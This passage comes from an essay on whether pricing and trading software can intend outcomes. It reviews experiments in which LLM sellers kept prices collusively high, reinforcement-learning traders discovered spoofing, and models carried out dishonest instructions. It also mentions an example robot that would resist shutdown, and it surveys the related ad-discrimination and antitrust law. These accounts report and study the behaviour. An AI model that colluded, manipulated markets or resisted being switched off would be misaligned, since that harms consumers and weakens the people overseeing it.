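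The average price was 2.00 with three patient DeepSeek sellers and 1.63 with four. With five, prices never settled, and the lowest averaged 1.51 after 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues describe the last two figures as 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they use the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers join the market. For four sellers it is about 1.33, so 1.63 is about 23% above it. Extra competitors may therefore erode high prices less than the paper suggests. Prices also stayed high when a large DeepSeek model faced a smaller one, averaging 1.78. High prices held up much less well against a rival that used Q-learning. Prices kept changing, and in the final period the lower of the two averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning.

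The figure of 1.33 comes from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), in which Jun Yeong Lee gave identical instructions to inexpensive models from four companies. In markets with four copies of the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain from not competing, Google's Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. All four models had the same written aim, but Gemini's pricing mostly helped its rivals achieve it.

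Haiku's 79% with four sellers is also much higher than the 0.19 it scored with three in Lee and Park's experiment. This may be because Lee gave it a table of the last 20 periods and let it keep notes, while Lee and Park gave it only the previous round's prices and its total profit. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that choices like these can decide the outcome. Models given their rivals' past prices, which set a price every period, could keep prices high even when all customers bought from the cheapest seller. Models given summaries of their own profits, which chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 periods, moved towards the competitive level. An owner might choose the second arrangement to save money, since it needs fewer requests to the model, and not because they want lower prices.

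Telling a model not to collude has had very different effects. It lowered GPT-5-mini's prices almost to cost. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, but not to the competitive level. Lee describes another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a prohibition in the instructions didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

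In most of these experiments the sellers could communicate only through prices, but even that can be enough for them to divide up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms came to specialise in different products without messaging each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models in a simulated vending-machine business used other communication channels to collude. Colluding in this way comes closer to an intention than setting a high price does, because sellers who work out an arrangement with each other have settled on a particular result.

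### Obstacles, useless keys and internal maps

Pricing experiments test for goals indirectly. A more direct test is to obstruct the agent. Gervais and Nay subjected an AI agent to a cascade of failures while it worked on a task, and it kept to its objective. In a second experiment, negotiating agents came up with strategies that nobody had programmed. When a system changes its methods but keeps its objective, that is a good sign that it is pursuing a goal and not just following a routine. It doesn't show whose goal it is, since an agent carrying out its owner's instruction would persist in the same way.

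In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour and examined the internal activity of an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

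The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71% against 76%). Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal lets us predict most of what it did, but not its detours towards the key.

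The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, which included the positions of the model and the goal, and also recovered plans several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in words, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

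This is some evidence for the kind of internal state that representationalists require. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may make sense on the model's own inaccurate map, and behaviour alone could not reveal that. But a model can record where the goal is without wanting to reach it, just as a road map records where a town is. Reading the goal's position with a probe also doesn't show that this information caused the next move. To test that, the researchers would have to alter the information and see whether the model headed somewhere else, much as Fish and colleagues altered the plans.

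### A want, an instruction or a part

Suppose a language model has kept a shop's price high and written that it did so to protect long-term profit. The model might want profit. Its owner gave it that want, but an employee's aims at work often come from an employer too. This reading is supported by the fact that the model's plans affect its prices, and that some models adjust sensibly when their rival or the available information changes.

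Alternatively, only the owner wants anything, and the model carries out its instructions as written. That explains why DeepSeek's prices followed the discount factor in its instructions so closely. It explains less clearly why the same instruction produced an index of 0.79 with one model and 0 with another, though the models may differ only in how well they carry it out.

A model that reads "You are the pricing manager of a firm" may instead be playing that part, writing and charging what it has learned such a person would. Managers often warn against price wars, so the character does too. This would explain why harmless changes of wording move prices so much. It would also explain GPT-5-mini's behavior, if the model has learned that managers hold prices up when they think long-term and slash them when they think short-term. The useless key fits this explanation too, because keys in games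 usually have a use.

The title of manager can't be essential, because prices still rose above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues asked their models to assist a user in setting a price. Playing a part doesn't rule out wanting, either. If treating a model as a profit-seeking manager reliably predicts its prices, Dennett would say that it wants profit for as long as it plays the part. A dispositionalist would also want to know how the model behaves outside the part. An actor who plays a miser may hoard coins on stage every evening and give them away at home, so the performance doesn't show that the actor loves money.

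Researchers could separate the readings by varying the instruction and the role independently.

| What the prompt contains | The model wants profit | It carries out the owner's want | It plays a pricing manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise profit, role of a charity volunteer | Pursues profit | Pursues profit | Prices shift to suit the new role |
| Role of a pricing manager, no stated aim | Pursues profit | No consistent aim | Pursues profit |
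| Neither | Pursues profit | No consistent aim | No consistent aim |

They would also have to erase the model's notes, since plans from earlier periods may repeat the old aim. They should stop reporting profit every period too, because the reports hint at what the owner cares about. If the model still sacrificed other things for profit after these changes, that would be strong evidence that the want was its own.

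None of the pricing experiments above went that far. The closest they came was instructing models to avoid collusion, and GPT-5-mini's response is evidence against a lasting want for profit. It could have charged the competitive price of 1.47 without colluding and earned about 0.22 a period, but it charged 1.04 and earned about a tenth as much. DeepSeek-V3.1's prices stayed above the competitive level after a warning, but this doesn't clearly show a more persistent aim, because its instructions still told it to maximise profit. It may only have been trying to satisfy both of its owner's requests.

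## Advertising and trading results that no owner asked for

A high price set by a pricing program at least earns money for the owner, even if the owner never thought about it. Principal attribution is harder to apply to results that bring the owner no benefit, or that the owner would have forbidden. On Facebook, a careers advert meant equally for men and women was shown mainly to men. In simulated markets, trading programs whose only goal was profit have learned to mislead other traders.

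### A careers advert that reached more men

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert in 191 countries offering information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They instructed Facebook to show it to adults of both sexes. Men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times, a gap of 28%. Among people aged 35 to 44, the gap was 45%.

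Lambrecht and Tucker ruled out several explanations. Women were more likely than men to click on the advert (0.167% of views against 0.131%), so the software wasn't just avoiding people who would ignore it. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women the advert reached had no clear connection with women's education, employment or legal equality in each country, which counts against the idea that the software had picked up local prejudice.

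The best remaining explanation is price. Facebook suggests how much advertisers should bid for each group of users. Its suggested bids averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women, with a larger difference between ages 25 and 44.

A simplified auction, with no quality score, shows how this could produce the gap. The advert with the highest expected payment wins. The careers website bid up to 20 cents a click in most countries. At the click rates above, that bid would be worth 26 cents per thousand views by men and 33 cents per thousand by women. If a shoe shop will pay 20 cents for a thousand views by men but 40 cents for a thousand by women, because women buy more of its shoes, the careers advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though women click on it more often. Real auctions have many bidders with different budgets, so the skew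 is only partial.

Women who clicked on a separate online retailer's adverts were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, which supports the price explanation. But Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the rival bids, and they call their evidence for it suggestive rather than conclusive.

They found the same direction of skew when they ran similar adverts in the United States on other platforms.

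| Platform | Women's share of views | Click rate, women | Click rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 44% | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Google's display network | 41% | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 44% | not reported | not reported |

The Google figure leaves out viewers whose sex Google did not know. On Instagram, men clicked more often, so the software's click predictions may have added to the effect of price.

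### Same budget, same target, different audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the price explanation by running identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. An advertiser could therefore reach a higher proportion of women by spending more, without changing the advert or the target audience.

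Price was only part of the explanation. When the researchers ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, one about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics an audience more than 90% female. They then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. (Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers targeted North Carolina voters so that a viewer's location indicated their race.) Because all the adverts faced the same rival bidders, competition for women's attention can't explain these differences.

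The skew was there from the start, before Facebook's software could respond to who clicked. In one experiment, researchers took pictures that they expected to interest mainly men or mainly women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the target was all adult users in the United States, the hidden "male" pictures reached an audience about 60% male, and the hidden "female" pictures one about 45% male. People could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, but we can't tell from a few dozen test campaigns how large the skew is for employers' adverts in general.

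### What regulators and courts have done

Facebook had argued in court that its advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where, how and when they published their adverts. Its 2019 settlement with civil rights groups reflected that view. According to Claims Journal, Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers target job or housing adverts by age or gender. ProPublica reports that it tested the new system with researchers and found that delivery was still skewed, partly because of the adverts' content.

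Limits on targeting can also make it harder to correct an unbalanced audience. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance theirs by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook refused to approve the campaigns because a job advert may not exclude either sex.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department challenged how Meta, Facebook's parent company, delivered housing adverts. It alleged that Meta's housing advertising system discriminated against users by race, sex and other characteristics. In the settlement, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and gave up a tool for finding audiences for housing adverts. It also built a "Variance Reduction System" to reduce disparities in who sees them. The Justice Department later announced that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026.

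*Facebook job ads illegally discriminate, female truckers*, from Air Freight News, describes a further complaint, made to the US employment regulator, that some job adverts had audiences more than 99% male. In 2023, a California appeals court allowed Samantha Liapes, then 48, to sue over her claim that Facebook had withheld insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had failed to show that its job advert algorithm did not discriminate by gender. The ruling also required Meta to revise the algorithm, KVIA reports. Global Witness had gathered the evidence using real vacancies and gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to a lawyer for the Dutch complainants in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). France's rights defender, the Défenseur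 des droits, also found that the system discriminated. Meta replied that it disagreed and was considering its options, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

The Dutch ruling did not depend on finding anyone who wanted women to miss the adverts. American employment law likewise requires no discriminatory intent for disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another. It separates this from disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as sex.

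### Whether anyone wanted the skew

The careers website had asked for its ad to be shown to both men and women, and it gained nothing from a mainly male audience. It got almost as many clicks from women (3,507) as from men (3,570), because women saw the ad less often but clicked at a higher rate. Lambrecht and Tucker considered whether the software was deliberately equalising clicks, but clicks were far from equal across age groups.

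The other advertisers wanted women's attention for their own products. A shoe shop that outbids the careers website has probably never heard of it, and gains nothing if women miss the job information. The skew came from all the bids together, but combining the bidders' wants doesn't create a want for the skew.

Meta is a harder case because it designed the auction and earns money from it. Before 2019 its managers may not have known how skewed some audiences were. They can no longer claim ignorance, but they could know about the skew without wanting it. For a dispositionalist, the test is whether Meta would remove the skew if doing so cost nothing. If it would, Meta tolerated the skew for the sake of revenue. The Variance Reduction System is weak evidence either way, because Meta built it under a legal settlement.

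The remaining question is whether the optimizer itself aimed at a male audience. To answer it, we need a definition of intention that applies to software. The need is more urgent in trading law, because some conduct is an offence only if the trader had a particular intention.

### Orders that nobody means to fill

Spoofing means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at $10. The trader places orders to buy 20,000 shares at $9.99. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $10.05. The trader sells the 1,000 shares for an extra $50 and cancels the buy orders.

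Honest traders often cancel orders. A market maker who offers to buy at $9.99 may withdraw the offer a second later because of bad news. Spoofing differs in what the trader intended when placing the order. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Recklessness is not enough, according to guidance from the US derivatives regulator. Cancellation rates alone don't reliably identify spoofing, since a market maker in a fast-moving market may cancel nearly everything and a spoofer may need only a few false orders a day.

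A program can learn to do this without anyone suggesting it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd (2022) rewarded a reinforcement-learning trader for profit in a simulated stock market, and it discovered spoofing. Takanobu Mizuta (2020) obtained a similar result in *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful strategies. The best strategy it found was to manipulate the price, although Mizuta had not built it to do so.

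These simulations show that an instruction to make profit can be enough to produce market manipulation. They don't show how often this happens in real markets, where other traders may learn to ignore suspicious orders and surveillance could make spoofing unprofitable. Byrd also trained software to recognise spoofing and used it to adjust the trader's rewards. The trader then avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have made by spoofing. An owner who wants profit without manipulation may therefore have to design the reward to discourage manipulation.

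### Separating aims from side effects

Hal Ashton (2022) drew up seven requirements for a legal definition of intent that could apply to algorithms, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) summarise in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result, and intent is judged by the agent's own view of the world. An agent can intend a result that is unlikely or that it fails to bring about. If it intends a result, it also intends the steps necessary to achieve it. Intending to do something later requires a commitment to doing it. The definition should also leave room for indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even without wanting anybody to die.

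Ward and colleagues' definition meets all of these requirements except the last, because they set out to capture only direct intent. In their main example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still have wanted to start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect, although he knew it would happen.

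In general, an agent that follows policy π intends outcome O if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with O fixed as it would be under π.

In words, once O is certain, the agent could do something else and be at least as well off. If an agent acts for several reasons, O can be a set of outcomes, but the set must contain nothing unnecessary. Otherwise, adding Alice's car to a set that contains the insurance money would make the car's destruction count as intended too.

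### The test on the skewed advert

The optimizer's utility is the number of clicks. Suppose that with $100 it can get 500 clicks by buying the cheapest views, which produces an audience that is 56% male, but only 400 by dividing the views evenly between men and women.

Suppose a charity pays for extra views by men, so that the total audience is 56% male whatever the optimizer does, and clicks from those extra views don't count. The even plan still gets only 400 clicks, compared with 500 from the cheapest views. The optimizer would still choose the cheapest views, so the skew is a side effect. If the charity instead guaranteed 500 clicks under either plan, the even plan would be just as good, which shows that the clicks are intended.

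The optimizer might still pick individual men as a means of getting clicks, and Ward and colleagues count such means as intended. In one of their examples, a robot that has to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. But they also say that intention depends on the agent's own model. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know that they were the same person.

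An optimizer that is given prices but no information about sex is in a similar position. It buys cheap views, most of which happen to be by men. The lumber adverts are less clear. If the software predicted clicks from the viewer's sex, it chose men as a means to clicks, much as a manager might hire only men because customers prefer them. If it predicted clicks from the pages people had liked, the link with sex could be a by-product. Ali and colleagues' experiments show that the software classified the pictures and steered the adverts accordingly, but not which facts about viewers it used. Someone with access to the model could test whether it used sex by changing the recorded sex of otherwise identical users.

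Meta could still count as indirectly intending the skew if its managers know that a certain kind of job advert will almost certainly reach mostly men and they run the auction anyway. The careers website did not know this, so it would not have intended the skew directly or indirectly.

### The test on the spoofed order

The spoofer clearly intends the price to move. If the price were going to rise to $10.05 anyway, the spoofer would do better to place no false orders and avoid the risk of having to buy 20,000 unwanted shares.

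Intent to cancel takes more care to establish because it depends on which alternative the spoofer's conduct is compared with. If the alternative is placing no orders, the price rise alone explains the conduct, and cancellation isn't needed to explain it. If the alternative is placing the same orders and leaving them in the market, cancellation is needed. Leaving the orders there would be just as good as cancelling them if nobody could ever fill them, so the purpose of cancelling is to prevent them from being filled. If cancelling was part of the policy when the trader placed the orders, the intention was there from the beginning. Ward and colleagues' definition allows both comparisons, and a court applying the Dodd-Frank wording would need the one with orders left in place.

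They also offer a behavioural version for cases where nobody knows what the system values. An observer makes an outcome certain and sees whether the system changes its policy, much as in the adaptation test. An investigator could test a trading program this way in a simulated market.

| Change to the simulated market | Program that wants its orders filled | Program that spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| Traders can see the orders but never fill them | Stops placing them | Keeps placing them |
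| Traders can fill the orders but not see them beforehand | Keeps placing them | Stops placing them |

This would be far better evidence than a cancellation rate, but it works only if the program is still learning or plans ahead. Even a program that is still learning may fail Ashton's requirement of foresight. A Q-learning trader could have a high table entry for "place a large order to buy, then sell" even if nothing in the program predicts how other traders will respond. In that case the owner wanted only profit and the program foresaw nothing, but the market was still harmed by what looks exactly like spoofing. If the offence depends on intent, there may then be no one to convict, unless the court also counts what the owner learned while the program was running, as the judges in *Quoine* were willing to do.

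Language models are easier to question, but their answers are not always easier to interpret. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 advise a user who asked about chewing aspirin for a possible heart attack. It told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to call for help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. The same reasoning would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about. Telling a language-model trader that "the price will rise anyway" could similarly make it suspect that the request concerned manipulation, so the investigator would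 learn little about what it had intended before.

### Owners who ask only for profit

Owners may have their own reasons for leaving the method to the machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report after each roll. When they only had to set the machine a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

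The goal-setters never had to write "report a six when the roll is a two". Many people who would not have written that rule were evidently willing to choose a goal that had the same effect. An owner who says "I never told it to cheat" is therefore giving only weak evidence that they didn't want cheating. The machine may not refuse either, since Köbis and colleagues found in further experiments that language models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

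Not every owner who asks for profit is like the people in this experiment. They could have chosen accuracy instead, and the task was so simple that it was obvious how a machine could earn more. A shopkeeper or an investment firm asks for profit because businesses normally want it, and may not know that a program could make it by spoofing. The careers website gained nothing from its skewed audience, so there is no reason to suspect that it was hiding behind a vague instruction.

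An investigator can learn more from what an owner does after finding out about the dishonest method and a way to stop it. Suppose a firm's engineers show its managers that the trading program is spoofing, and that a filter like Byrd's would stop it but reduce profit. If the managers decline the filter, they can no longer say they didn't know about the program's methods. If they also ask the engineers to stop producing such reports, it becomes hard to believe that they had wanted only honest profit all along.

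## How price-fixing law assigns intent when software sets the price

Price-fixing takes at least two firms, and the law normally requires an agreement between them. Customers may pay the same high price whether sellers agreed on it or just followed each other's prices, but usually only the agreement is illegal. When software sets the price, courts have to decide whose agreement to look for.

### Why courts look for an agreement

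Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts now treat all of these as agreements, which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds" or "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements between firms. Harrington notes that EU courts have defined an agreement in similar terms, such as a "concurrence of wills". Article 101 also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

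These phrases describe states of mind, but American courts are rarely convinced without evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington divides price-fixing into three steps: firms communicate, they adopt strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts, and prices rise. Only the communication is illegal. As Judge Richard Posner put it, a firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", as long as it hasn't discussed this with them. Lawyers call this kind of uncoordinated price increase conscious parallelism.

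Judges tolerate parallel pricing partly because collusion is hard to prove. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning, they may be colluding, or the wholesale price may have gone up, and nobody can read the managers' minds to check. Courts also have trouble deciding what to order. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how anyone could make a firm set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". So a firm can legally want a high price, and even charge one in the hope that a rival will too.

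### A human agreement carried out by software

When people agree to fix prices, using software to do it makes little legal difference. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) describes a 2016 decision by the UK's competition authority against two online poster sellers who had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. In the United States, David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 to a similar conspiracy among poster sellers, who had agreed how their software would set prices and written code to do it.

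The authorities examined what the sellers intended. The programs carried out the sellers' agreement, so it didn't matter whether a program wanted anything, just as it wouldn't matter what an employee wanted when changing price labels by hand.

### A message from a booking platform

People had done less to coordinate in *Eturas*, a 2016 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared online booking system. The company that ran it capped the agencies' discounts, told them about the cap through the system's internal messages, and changed the software to apply it.

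The agencies had not negotiated the cap with each other. The court still allowed judges to presume that an agency that knew about the message had joined a concerted practice, unless it had, for example, publicly distanced itself from the cap or reported it to the authorities. The Lithuanian court then had to decide which agencies had known about the message.

Liability depended on what the agencies knew, not on what they wanted. An agency that would have preferred to offer bigger discounts could still be liable if it knew about the cap and did nothing. An agency that never learned of the message had not colluded, even though the same software limited its discounts.

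### Rivals that use the same pricing vendor

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Sethi writes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that landlords who used its main product had to share private data about their leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and that RealPage collected such data on more than 11 million apartments. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that RealPage's software cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023.

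In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software used landlords' private data to set rents and included features designed to limit rent reductions. It also alleged that competing property managers had shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the alleged agreements were to share and use the information to align how landlords set prices. The government's theory therefore didn't depend on landlords agreeing on any particular rent.

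RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Its software may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, and any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent reductions, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reports. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). There was no trial and no decision on any question of fact or law, according to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), so nobody established what RealPage or the landlords had intended.

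Several landlords have settled with the government separately. Some states are still pursuing RealPage and argue that the federal deal does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

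In 2023, a judge did consider the landlords' state of mind in the renters' case, but only to decide whether the allegations were strong enough to proceed. For the judge, the most persuasive evidence of an agreement was that each landlord had supplied private data knowing that its rivals were doing the same. Like the court in *Eturas*, the judge considered what participants knew about the arrangement they had joined.

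Hotel customers in Las Vegas were less successful in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, their suit against the software company Cendyn and hotels that used its program GuestRev to help set room prices. GuestRev used each hotel's own private data and its rivals' public prices, but did not pool the hotels' private data. The customers originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations, but they dropped this claim on appeal, according to Mondaq. They still argued that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

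On Sethi's reading, the ruling treats the hotels' decisions to buy the software as lawful parallel conduct, even if each hotel expected its rivals to buy it too. The customers had dropped their claim about an agreement among the hotels, so the case is weaker authority on that point than it might seem. It also ended without a trial, so the court never established what the hotels had expected.

The different results for landlords and hotels depended heavily on private data, and Sethi thinks giving it that much weight is a mistake. A vendor could recommend slightly higher prices to all its clients at once, check each client's profit, and repeat until the increases stopped raising profits. This method needs only each client's own sales figures and public prices, so RealPage could comply with its settlement and still coordinate rents. A vendor could also pool private data and use it to help each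 client compete.

On this argument, the court should look at what the software maximises. If the two shops in the earlier example used the same vendor and it maximised their combined profit, it would recommend the high price to both. If it maximised each shop's profit separately, taking the other's price as given, it would recommend the low price. Someone at the vendor chose what the software maximises, so that choice is also evidence of what the vendor wanted.

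A newer case involves software that left people less to decide. *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California drivers sued petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP and 7-Eleven in June 2026. The companies run more than 1,700 stations in the state. The drivers allege that a program from Kalibrate Fuel Systems used shared confidential data to change prices automatically, adding as much as 22 cents a gallon to petrol and 33 cents to diesel. If so, the operators may not have considered most individual prices, but they would still have chosen to join a system that shared their data.

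### What California and New York require

The drivers' case is among the first under AB 325, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more people or firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the algorithm's recommended price.

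AB 325 does not separately require proof that a firm knew how the algorithm worked. But a firm can hardly make an agreement or coerce someone without knowing anything about it, so human knowledge still matters. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rental housing. It applies to software that collects information such as rents from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. Landlords and vendors can be liable if they act "knowingly or with reckless disregard". Recklessness could cover a landlord who suspects the software is coordinating rents but deliberately avoids finding out.

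Neither law does much about two shops that each run their own learning program. New York's applies only when landlords' information goes through the same software, and California's requires both a shared algorithm and either an agreement or coercion.

### A program that counts on rivals to follow

One firm can raise prices across a market by itself if it correctly predicts that others will follow. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon did this with a program called Project Nessie. In September 2024 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed under the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and can apply to a firm that has made no agreement with its competitors.

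The FTC still had to make allegations about Amazon's purpose. *Ethyl*, an earlier appeals ruling that Sethi discusses, held that conduct without an agreement is unfair only if there is some sign of oppressiveness, such as evidence that the firm intended to harm competition. The judge found the FTC's allegations about Amazon's intent sufficient. If a retailer's program had produced the same prices without anyone planning it, the FTC would probably have no case on this basis. So one company's intention can substitute for an agreement under the FTC Act, but a person must still have had that intention.

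### Programs that learn by themselves

According to Brambilla, no EU or national authority has penalised firms whose programs learned on their own to collude. Sethi likewise describes the American arguments about such programs as anticipatory. Harrington's analysis, the best known, starts from the story of the two managers and their learning software.

Harrington argues that the firms have not broken section 1. The programs use only ordinary market data, such as past prices and sales, so the firms have not communicated in the way that courts require. The managers decided independently and did not foresee that prices would rise together, so they had no shared understanding.

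A company can be guilty because of what its employees agreed, even if they were disobeying orders. It might therefore be guilty because of what its software agreed, but only if software can agree to something. Harrington doubts that it can, and cites Searle's Chinese Room argument. In a closed room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces answers good enough to convince people outside that the person understands Chinese. Searle concludes that following formal rules, which is all a computer program does, is not enough for understanding. Similarly, two programs could coordinate their prices without understanding that they were doing so.

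Even a program that understood its own prices would also need to understand its rival. Each program would have to charge the high price because it understood that the other was doing so for the same reason. Harrington doesn't rule this out, but thinks a court is unlikely to be convinced.

The conclusion depends less on Searle than it may seem. Suppose both programs want high prices and understand each other perfectly. If they coordinate only through their prices, they are doing what two human managers may lawfully do. Harrington likewise argues that software programmed to obey the Sherman Act could not send rivals arbitrary messages unrelated to competing, but could respond to their prices. Proving that software has wants would therefore not be enough to prove its owners guilty.

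### Testing the program instead of the manager

Harrington proposes changing the law to prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. His reason is that a program's strategy, unlike a manager's, can in principle be observed.

Investigators could test for these properties by reading the code or running the program. For the Q-learning shop, they would only need to read the table's eight entries to find out which price the program would charge in each situation. For a neural network, they would probably have to vary rival prices while holding costs and demand fixed, and record the program's responses. A dispositionalist would want to know much the same thing, but investigators would not have to decide whether the program wanted anything. They could prohibit even the one-line matching script, which by the adaptation test wants neither profit nor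 a match.

The difficulty is deciding what to prohibit. In a simple market with two prices, Harrington would ban any program that set its price according to the rival's last price. He stresses that this would be wrong in real markets, where firms have good reasons to use rivals' prices, such as estimating demand. A useful measure of a proposed ban is the likelihood ratio:

P(program fails the test | it is collusive) / P(program fails the test | it is competitive).

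A high ratio does not guarantee that most of the programs that fail are collusive. Suppose 90% of collusive programs fail but only 10% of competitive ones do, a ratio of 9. If 10 of 200 programs are collusive, 9 of those will fail, along with 19 of the 190 competitive ones. About two thirds of the firms whose programs failed would have done nothing wrong. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing only where prices already looked suspicious.

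Harrington suggests using simulated markets to find better tests. Researchers would identify properties that programs have when prices end up high but not when prices end up competitive. They would then prohibit those properties and rerun the simulations to see whether prices fell. He thinks the FTC could enforce such a ban as a rule against unfair methods of competition. He proposed this before the ruling on Project Nessie, and the FTC might now have to explain why it could apply the ban without evidence of intent.

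### Whether firms can agree without intending to

Sethi accepts the Chinese Room argument and says that pricing algorithms have no intentions, but concludes that firms using collusive ones can still violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. American courts already recognise "tacit agreements", in which firms make no explicit promises but use some avoidable practice that helps them coordinate. Sethi argues that deploying a collusive algorithm is such a practice. The usual reasons for tolerating silent collusion don't apply, because investigators can test the algorithm and a court can order the firm to use a different one.

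| How the software raises prices | What a court would test | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| A firm programs it to follow rivals | Whether the code ties prices to what rivals do | Switch the program off |
| Separate programs learn to collude | Whether the program punishes price cuts in a simulation | Limit its memory or penalise collusion in its reward |
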